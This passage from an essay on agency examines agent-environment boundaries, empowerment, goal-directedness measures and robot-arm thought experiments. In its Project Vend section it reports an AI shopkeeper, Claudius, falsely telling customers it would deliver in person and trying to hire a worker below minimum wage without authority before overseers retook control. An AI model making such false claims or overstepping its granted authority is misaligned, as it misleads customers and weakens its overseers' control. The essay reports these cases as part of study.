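Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change the mathematics even when the machine stays the same. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Nan Jiang (2019) considers a program that learns to play a video game from shrunken copies of the screen. We can treat the shrinking step as part of either the environment or the agent.

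A smaller example from the same paper has two situations, A and B, which are equally likely. Only one action is available, and it earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The program can't tell the situations apart. If we attribute this blindness to the agent, the environment has two states, worth 1 and 0. If we attribute it to the environment, there is one state, worth 0.5. A standard theorem about how well a learned policy must perform then guarantees an average reward of 0.5 under the second description, but only

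$$0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$$

under the first. The program actually earns 0.5 on average in both cases, since it has only one thing to do.

Jiang lists several quantities that depend on the agent's boundary, including the value of each state, the best policy and that policy's reward. The average reward of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary, because we can measure that average by running the policy and recording its rewards.

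Range is one of the quantities that can change with the agent's boundary, because it depends on the best possible policy, and the boundary determines what we may change when we look for that policy. In the earlier example of the corridor with a gate, the task is to light only lamp 5 if the gate is open and only lamp 1 if it is shut. Suppose the roving arm's camera can see the gate, but the software that prepares the images crops it out. If this software is part of the agent, a better program could stop cropping, and the arm could guarantee success in three steps. If the software is part of the environment, every program has to work with cropped images, and the arm needs four steps.

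### The four commitments of a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that agency itself depends on choices like these. They use a definition, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, that a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. To judge each condition, an observer first has to make a choice that the system alone doesn't determine. Together, these four choices make up a reference frame.

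The first commitment is where to draw the agent's boundary, as with Bohr's stick and Jiang's shrunken screen. The second is how to decide where an action comes from. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues proposed using a causal model, which represents how variables affect one another, to identify agents, but they noted that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes.

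The third commitment is a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones, which we need because we can describe any system as if it had a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face a formal version of this problem, because a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed asking how useful it is to explain the system in terms of goals.

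The fourth commitment is a standard for what counts as adapting. A policy that assigns a fixed action to each input adapts if any change of output in response to input counts, but not if the policy itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, with no rigorous definition of a frame and no formal proof. The step from frame-dependent conditions to frame-dependent agency needs more support than they give it. A rock might fail one condition in some frames and a different one in the others, so that it is never an agent. The conclusion follows for a given system only if it meets all four conditions in one frame but not in another. They also describe the commitments as arbitrary but leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, so their argument gives no reason to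 think that all frames are equally good.

Counting lamp patterns requires only the first of these commitments, along with a horizon and a list of outcomes, so the count doesn't depend on whether the arm has goals.

### An arm that sends out a cart

Suppose the short bolted arm gets a wheeled cart that starts in cell 3 and has a hand like the roving arm's. At each step, the bolted arm can toggle lamp 3 itself, order the cart to move one cell, or order it to toggle the lamp in the cart's cell. The agent is anchored if it consists of the bolted arm alone, but at least partly mobile if it includes the cart, because part of its body then travels along the corridor.

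With the cart, the bolted arm can make exactly the patterns that the roving arm can make alone, in the same number of steps. This is true whether we count the cart as part of the bolted arm's body or as part of the corridor, as long as it responds to the same commands. But the choice affects whether the roving arm should also have the cart in a fair comparison. It should only if the cart is part of the corridor, and then the roving arm and the cart can work at opposite ends.

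| How we treat the cart | Short bolted arm, patterns within 9 steps | Roving arm, patterns within 9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| We remove it from the corridor | 2 | 28 |
| It is part of the bolted arm's body | 28 | 28 |
| It is part of the corridor, and both arms can use it | 28 | 32 |

Picking a row after seeing the results would make the comparison arbitrary. Once we state the boundary and apply the same rule to both robots, each row has one correct answer. Which row to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. A buyer who would have to pay for the cart should count it as part of the bolted robot and add its price. A factory that already owns a fleet of carts should let both robots use them.

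Speed also depends on the frame of reference, but this doesn't make it arbitrary. One train can be faster than another when measured from the platform and slower when measured from a third train. Physicists have a rule for converting measurements from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues do not yet have one for agency.

### Acting through vehicles and people

A cart that obeys every order is the simplest case of mediated action. A vehicle that someone drives from an office is similar. It lets the driver give new commands and receive new observations, as wheels and a camera do for a robot arm. Since the vehicle does no planning, it seems natural to treat the driver and vehicle as one mobile agent while the connection works. A delay in the connection reduces what this agent can do. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 3 metres before a command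 takes effect. If the connection fails, the driver can do only what she could do without the vehicle.

Someone who gives instructions to another person has less control over the details. If a manager asks a worker to light lamp 5, the worker chooses her own route. She may get around an obstacle that the manager doesn't know about, which lets the manager achieve more. She may also misunderstand or say no.

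Software can act through people without having a robot body. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a version of the language model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, Claudius decided what to stock, set prices and exchanged messages with customers. It could request physical labour through a tool, and Andon Labs employees restocked the shop. Anthropic reports that Claudius once told customers it would deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

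By the second phase, the business had vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius therefore influenced what people could buy there, even though it couldn't move the items itself. Anthropic reports that people had to deliver them and stack the shelves. Claudius also couldn't pay suppliers, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before every purchase.

Customers influenced Claudius as well. In the first phase, one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a trend for metal objects that Claudius sometimes sold below cost. Stocking the cubes was within Claudius's range, with Andon Labs' help, and within the range of any customer who could persuade Claudius to order them. Because two agents' ranges can overlap like this, we can't determine who was responsible for an outcome just by measuring range.

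### When a helper's range is the agent's own

Reliability affects how much a helper adds. Suppose lamp 5 stays dark unless a worker lights it, and she does so with probability $c$ when the short bolted arm asks, and never otherwise. Both states of the lamp are reachable for the arm, but unless $c$ is 1 it can guarantee only a dark lamp. Its empowerment over the lamp is

$$\log_2\!\left(1 + c\,(1-c)^{(1-c)/c}\right)$$

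bits for $c$ between 0 and 1. This comes to 0.76 bits if she complies 90% of the time and 0.32 if she complies half the time, compared with 1 bit for a lamp that the arm controls fully. Like the timer in the earlier example, a worker who lights the lamp whether or not the arm asks adds nothing to its range.

A helper who refuses some requests limits an agent differently from a tool that sometimes fails. Suppose a cart fails at random on one errand in ten, while a worker carries out nine kinds of request and always refuses the tenth. Over an even mix of requests, both succeed 90% of the time. The agent might achieve any of the ten outcomes with the cart, but it can't be certain of any on the first attempt. With the worker, it can be certain of nine but can never get the tenth. What an agent can do through a person therefore depends on that person's goals as well as her abilities, and it can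 change overnight if she changes her mind or quits.

None of the measures scores an agent higher because its helpers consent. A worker who obeys under threat may be more reliable than one who is free to refuse, and so may raise the agent's score more. The higher score reflects the agent's power over her, but she isn't part of its body, since she still has her own goals. If a helper can refuse, it is more accurate to attribute the outcome to the agent and helper as a group, as Peleg's effectivity functions do, and to state separately what the agent can do alone.

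Claudius had little power over the people it depended on. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. When staff convinced it that one of them had become the business's actual chief executive, the people overseeing the project took back control.

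Andon Labs later gave a larger role to Luna, an agent that also runs on Claude. The company gave it $100,000, a corporate credit card and the job of running a San Francisco shop with two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, still expects AI systems to be "bottlenecked by physical labour".

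In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had not enforced it consistently. It recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for its own policies and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Human staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (see also Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). We would need evidence that the staff generally dismiss people when Luna recommends it, and keep them when it doesn't, to count dismissals as part of what Luna can do through its helpers. A single dismissal that the staff themselves prompted is not enough to show this.

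## Whether agency comes in degrees

Every comparison between the roving arm and the bolted arms concerns what an agent can bring about, as does the question of how much Luna can get done through its staff. Martin goes further, concluding that the mobile robot has more agency because it can accomplish more. He needs little argument for this step because he takes agency to be the potential to do something. Anyone who defines agency differently needs a separate argument for it.

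The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. By this definition, a robot that never uses its wheels would gain no agency from them. The standard view in philosophy also ties action to intention, which would probably rule out both of Martin's robots as agents. But Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that starting from intentional human action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

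On any of these definitions, being able to cause more is not enough for having more agency. A boulder above a village could do more damage than a pebble, but neither has any agency. So we need to know what would make a robot arm an agent before we ask whether wheels would give it more agency.

### Three conditions for being an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient. The system must define itself as an individual, so that its boundary doesn't depend on an observer. It must be an active source of its interaction with the environment, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. It must also regulate that interaction by its own norms, which it can meet or fail to meet.

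A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother does not, because the mother drives the interaction, even though the kitten benefits. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they follow no norm of that person's, so they aren't actions.

Barandiaran and colleagues treat the side that systematically alters the conditions of an interaction as its source, even if the other side supplies most of the energy or has the larger effect. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it go through almost the same physical process, but the diver started hers by changing how she was interacting with the ground.

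The example of the tremor is a good argument for treating agency as a threshold, because a larger effect does not make up for a missing condition. A violent tremor may knock over a glass that a deliberate tap leaves standing, but that doesn't make the tremor a stronger action.

By this test, neither of Martin's robots is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether a Khepera, a small wheeled research robot, is an agent just because it can move around an arena. In their view, a robot usually counts as an individual only because its parts form one moving body, or because a designer or observer judges its performance. Having wheels does not give a robot norms of its own, and Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that systems which only satisfy norms imposed from outside should not serve as models of agency.

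Wheels could still help a robot meet the conditions by letting it drive to a charger and so maintain itself. But Barandiaran and colleagues also require the processes that make up an agent to depend on each other, so that each would run down without the rest. A robot can sit switched off for a year and start again, whereas a cell that stops its metabolism falls apart.

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, a paper on whether human–machine systems and groups can be autonomous agents, Tomczyk notes that the conditions don't require life. A factory together with the people who run and repair it might therefore meet them, even if none of its robots does.

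Agency can have a threshold and still come in degrees above it. Barandiaran and colleagues say that norms can be present more strongly or more weakly, and they describe "higher forms of agency" in animals that organise their behaviour over space and time. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces a path from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. Someone who accepts the threshold could therefore still say that a bird has more agency than a bacterium, but the reason would be how the bird organises its behaviour, not how far it can fly.

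### A threshold on empowerment and plasticity

Abel and colleagues suggest a threshold that a robot could pass much more easily, because it requires only that a system's empowerment and plasticity both be above zero. The system needs no goals, metabolism or self-made boundary.

The lamp corridor is a problem for this proposal. Plasticity there is always zero because nothing happens by chance, so none of the three arms would count as an agent. If one lamp started to flicker at random and an arm's program responded to it, that arm would count as one.

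Abel and colleagues admit that their result about deterministic environments may look puzzling, but argue that such an environment could not have unfolded differently, so the agent has no alternatives to react to. They also suggest measuring how observations affect an agent's beliefs or memory instead of its actions. An agent that can remember only five observations has lost some of its history by the seventh step, so a deterministic environment may look random to it.

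The suggestion about memory needs more work. If an arm's program involves no chance either, the run can unfold in only one way. Any information measure calculated from the actual probabilities is then zero, however much the arm forgets. The calculation would have to use probabilities based on the information available to the arm. It would also be strange if an arm could lose its agency by getting a better memory.

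Their definition already contains a simpler solution, because it takes the highest plasticity over a set of environments. We can include the corridor with the gate in that set and make the gate equally likely to be open or shut. A roving arm that sees the gate, then lights lamp 5 if it is open and lamp 1 if it is shut, has 1 bit of plasticity, because its actions reveal whether the gate was open. An arm that follows a fixed sequence of moves has none in any environment. This test separates programs that respond to what they observe from programs that don't, and a bolted arm can meet it as easily as a roving one.

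Another difficulty is that an agent's plasticity is its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If both are above zero for an arm in a corridor, they are also above zero for the corridor, so the proposal would count the corridor as an agent too. Abel and colleagues illustrate this symmetry with two poker players, where both sides should count as agents because each player's environment is the other player. To exclude a corridor with a random gate, which is not an agent, the proposal may need a condition such as interactional asymmetry.

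Even without these problems, the proposal wouldn't establish that more empowerment means more agency. Legal adulthood depends on age, which comes in degrees, but a person of 60 is no more an adult than a person of 30. Grading agency by both empowerment and plasticity would also require a rule for combining them, for example to rank a system with 20 bits of empowerment and 1 bit of plasticity against one with 10 bits of each. Abel and colleagues offer no such rule and leave a full analysis of agency to future work.

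### Five dimensions

Leonard Dung doesn't look for a single scale. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency by its position on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | seeking out certain states and keeping to them despite disturbances |
| Autonomy | starting to act without a prompt, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge |
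| Efficacy | affecting the world without someone else's mediation |
| Planning | making decisions that depend on one another over a long time |
| Intentionality | acting for reasons, and being able to reflect on them |

A system with no goals at all is not an agent, however well it does on the other dimensions. Dung's example is a robot that picks its movements at random. It needs nobody's help to move or change its surroundings, but its behaviour has no purpose. Giving the robot wheels would let it bring about far more, but it still would not be an agent.

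Taken literally, "system A has more agency than system B" means that A is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system is higher on some dimension, we can only compare them dimension by dimension. Set inclusion orders lamp patterns in the same way, and it also leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose a bolted arm learns from experience and plans a week of production but needs people to bring it parts, while a wheeled cleaning robot follows fixed rules and needs no help. The arm is ahead on autonomy and planning and the cleaner is ahead on efficacy, so neither has more agency overall.

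Putting an arm on wheels without changing its program would most directly affect its efficacy, which in Dung's sense depends on how much a system relies on others, not on how far it can reach. Efficacy is lowest when a person has to carry out everything the system proposes, higher when a person supervises and assists, and highest when the system acts on the physical world without help. An arm bolted in place already acts directly when it welds whatever comes within reach. Wheels raise its efficacy if they let it fetch parts that someone used to bring. If they only let it weld at a second bench, it accomplishes more, but its efficacy stays the same.

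Dung argues that paraplegia does not diminish a person's agency, because people with paraplegia have many ways to affect the world directly. In his view, someone with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move except to communicate with her eyes, does have diminished agency. She is still an agent and has high values on the other four dimensions, but she lacks efficacy because other people have to act on what she communicates.

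The paraplegia case counts against the rule that less mobility means less agency. A person who cannot walk may reach fewer places in a given time, at least without a wheelchair or a lift, but Dung finds no loss of agency in that. If we treat robots the same way, a robot arm bolted in place that can work on what is in front of it has no less agency than an arm on wheels.

The locked-in case is harder to interpret. Suppose the woman gets an eye tracker that steers a robot arm, so that nobody has to act for her any more. On Dung's account, her agency has increased. But it also fits the facts to say that she has the same goals, plans and reasons as before and now has more power to act on them. The case does count against grading agency by a single number, because assigning one would require deciding how much her lost efficacy weighs against everything she has kept.

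Dung defends the five dimensions as useful for comparing people, animals and machines. That is a reasonable standard, but it leaves open whether efficacy is part of agency or a separate property that is useful to record alongside it.

### Goal-directedness and power

Some researchers measure to what extent a system pursues a goal, and try to keep this separate from how much it can do. They treat goal-directedness as only part of agency, though an important part. Still, their measures show what it would mean for two robots to be equally agentic but differ in power.

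MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps us to predict what it does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a goal $U$, it is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

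where $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $n_D$ is the number of options at each, and $\pi'(D)$ is the probability that a model $\pi'$ gives to the option actually taken. The models come from a set with one member for each level of success at the goal, the most random policy that achieves that level. The score is therefore how much better we predict the behaviour by assuming the goal than by assuming random choice.

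In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and chooses a direction. If it always goes to the cheese, it scores 1 bit. If it does so 80% of the time, the best model gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8, and the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

The score depends on the body. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it is zero for a goal the system cannot affect, so the short bolted arm can never be goal-directed towards lighting lamp 5. They also show that the highest possible score grows with the number of options. Suppose the goal is that at least one lamp is lit after one step, and all three arms light lamp 3. The short bolted arm scores 1 bit because only one of its two options achieves the goal. The roving arm scores 2 bits because only one of its four options does. The long bolted arm scores 0.42 bits because three of its four options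 do.

The same act toward the same goal therefore gets three different scores. This makes sense if we treat MEG as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do, since doing well at an easy task could easily be an accident. They found the same effect in a simulated grid with a cliff, where the score of an optimal policy fell as they enlarged the goal area from one square to four. A lower score for an arm with a longer reach therefore doesn't mean that the reach makes the arm pursue its goals less.

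Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier work, including MEG, for mixing goal-directedness with capability. They define it as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

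Here $R_\pi$ is the system's result on the task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of choosing at random, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the best result possible with the system's capabilities. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its capabilities, even if it doesn't complete the task.

We can apply this to the arms if the goal is to light as many lamps as possible in eleven steps and we count the body among an arm's capabilities:

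| Arm and what it does | Lamps lit | Most it could light | Average at random | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bolted arm lights lamp 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Long bolted arm lights all its lamps | 3 | 3 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Roving arm lights lamp 3 and stops | 1 | 5 | 1.16 | −0.04 |
| Roving arm lights four lamps | 4 | 5 | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| Roving arm lights all five | 5 | 5 | 1.16 | 1 |

The roving arm in the fourth row accomplishes more than either bolted arm but is less goal-directed than both. If someone puts wheels on the short bolted arm and it keeps lighting only lamp 3, even though it is able to drive, its score falls from 1 to slightly below 0. A more powerful agent can therefore be less goal-directed. If all three arms do as well as they can, they get the same score.

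Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in March and April 2025 on tasks with three to five toy blocks. In one task, the model had to stack the two tallest blocks and could measure each block as often as it liked, with some error each time. The researchers recorded how accurately each model estimated a single block's height when this was its only task, then simulated how good its tower would be if it measured that carefully in the larger task. Most models did worse than their abilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. A model's goal-directedness, meaning how fully it used its abilities, was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance. These results support treating goal-directedness and performance as separate quantities, although all eight models are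 now old.

It is difficult to separate goal-directedness from ability by behaviour alone, because a system may pursue a goal and still fail through lack of ability. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through grid mazes to a goal. It chose optimal moves less often as the mazes got larger and had more walls. The researchers then decoded the model's internal activity and found a coarse map of the maze, which was broadly consistent with the model's moves. Some wrong turns may therefore have been sensible given an inaccurate map.

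Other errors looked more like distraction. When the maze contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers need to examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour. That would apply to robots too, since a wheeled robot may stay at its bench because it has a poor map, a weak motor or no goal that involves the other bench.

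### A prisoner who can still walk

Philosophers distinguish ability from opportunity. A prisoner in a locked cell is still able to walk, but she has no opportunity to walk to the station. Once someone unlocks the door, she can go without first learning anything or recovering from anything.

Measures of range combine agency and power. Shutting the gate in the corridor cuts the roving arm's patterns from 32 to 8 without changing the arm. It would be natural to say that the arm had lost power, but odd to say that it had lost three quarters of its agency. This is perhaps the best argument for separating agency from power. When people say that prison robs someone of her agency, they usually mean her freedom to act, which Carter set out to measure.

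The distinction also divides Martin's anchored robots into two kinds. Like the prisoner, a wheeled robot bolted to the floor has the ability to drive but no opportunity, whereas an arm built without wheels lacks the ability. Someone who identifies agency with a system's abilities could therefore say that the bolted-down robot has as much agency as a free one, and that only the arm has less.

Whether a missing wheel counts as a missing ability or a missing opportunity depends on whether the body is part of the agent. Silver and colleagues treat the body as part of the environment, so for them the missing wheel is a missing opportunity for the program. Everitt and colleagues' definition avoids the issue by counting resources and capabilities together and measuring how fully the system uses them.

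### Plants, learning and the size of goals

The John Templeton Foundation (2023) defines agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment. It introduces biological agency with a 1950s film of a white blood cell chasing a bacterium between red blood cells. Agency is easier to see in this chase than in a plant, which spends its life in one place and acts mainly by growing, but growth can also count as agency under this definition.

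Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a living system is an agent whenever it has to regulate its interaction with its surroundings to survive. Plants probably pass this test. A plant that grows towards the light builds and maintains its own body, changes how much light it receives, and dies if it gets too little. A wheeled factory robot can move around but doesn't pass, so by this definition the ability to change location is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency.

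A plant's range isn't fixed either. If its roots spread at a steady speed in every direction, doubling the time multiplies the volume of soil it can reach by eight. For a robot that drives at a steady speed over an open floor, doubling the time multiplies the area it can reach by four. A bolted arm is a poor model for anchored agents in general because it can't grow.

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished plants from animals in *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999). A plant has internal states that respond to its surroundings and control what it does, but natural selection gave those states their role. What they indicate helps to explain why plants of this kind are built as they are, but not why a particular plant behaves as it does. When an animal learns, its own experience gives an internal state control over its behaviour because of what that state indicates, so the animal acts for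 reasons of its own. Dung cites Dretske in arguing that high autonomy requires learning, since a system that runs on built-in responses is still largely under its designer's control.

Dretske's argument also makes mobility irrelevant. A bolted arm that learns what to do from experience would be closer to agency than a wheeled robot with a fixed program, and any plants that turned out to learn in the relevant way would qualify without moving. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the learning requirement, because they think even a bacterium has norms of its own. So the example of plants supports the view that agency has a threshold, but people who accept a threshold still disagree about which side plants are on. Dung's account can describe both sides of this dispute, since a plant can have minimal goal-directedness and efficacy without much autonomy.

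The biologist Michael Levin proposed a graded measure that applies to plants, animals and machines. He compares systems by the size, in space and time, of the largest goals they can work towards, and calls the region those goals cover a cognitive light cone. A person who plants a forest for her grandchildren has a goal that extends over many hectares and decades.

This measure is closer to Martin's idea that agency has a range, but the range belongs to the goal rather than the body. A roving arm that only tries to keep lamp 3 lit has a goal one cell wide, even though it can reach all five cells. If the short bolted arm uses the cart to keep the whole corridor lit, its goal is five cells wide. Wheels would increase an arm's agency on this measure only if they let it work towards larger goals. They may often do so, since it is hard to work towards something one cannot affect.

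Movement doesn't by itself give an organism large goals. Barandiaran and colleagues note that a swimming bacterium senses only a series of rising and falling concentrations, not its own displacement, so only an observer can tell how far it has moved. They add that honeybees may find their way back to the hive by restoring a remembered sequence of views, which gives them the order of places but not the distances between them.

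Levin's measure also leaves some pairs of agents unranked. Compare a tree that maintains itself for 300 years within a few metres with an insect that forages over a kilometre for two weeks. The tree's goal extends further in time and the insect's extends further in space, so to say which has more agency, we would need to decide how to weigh time against distance.
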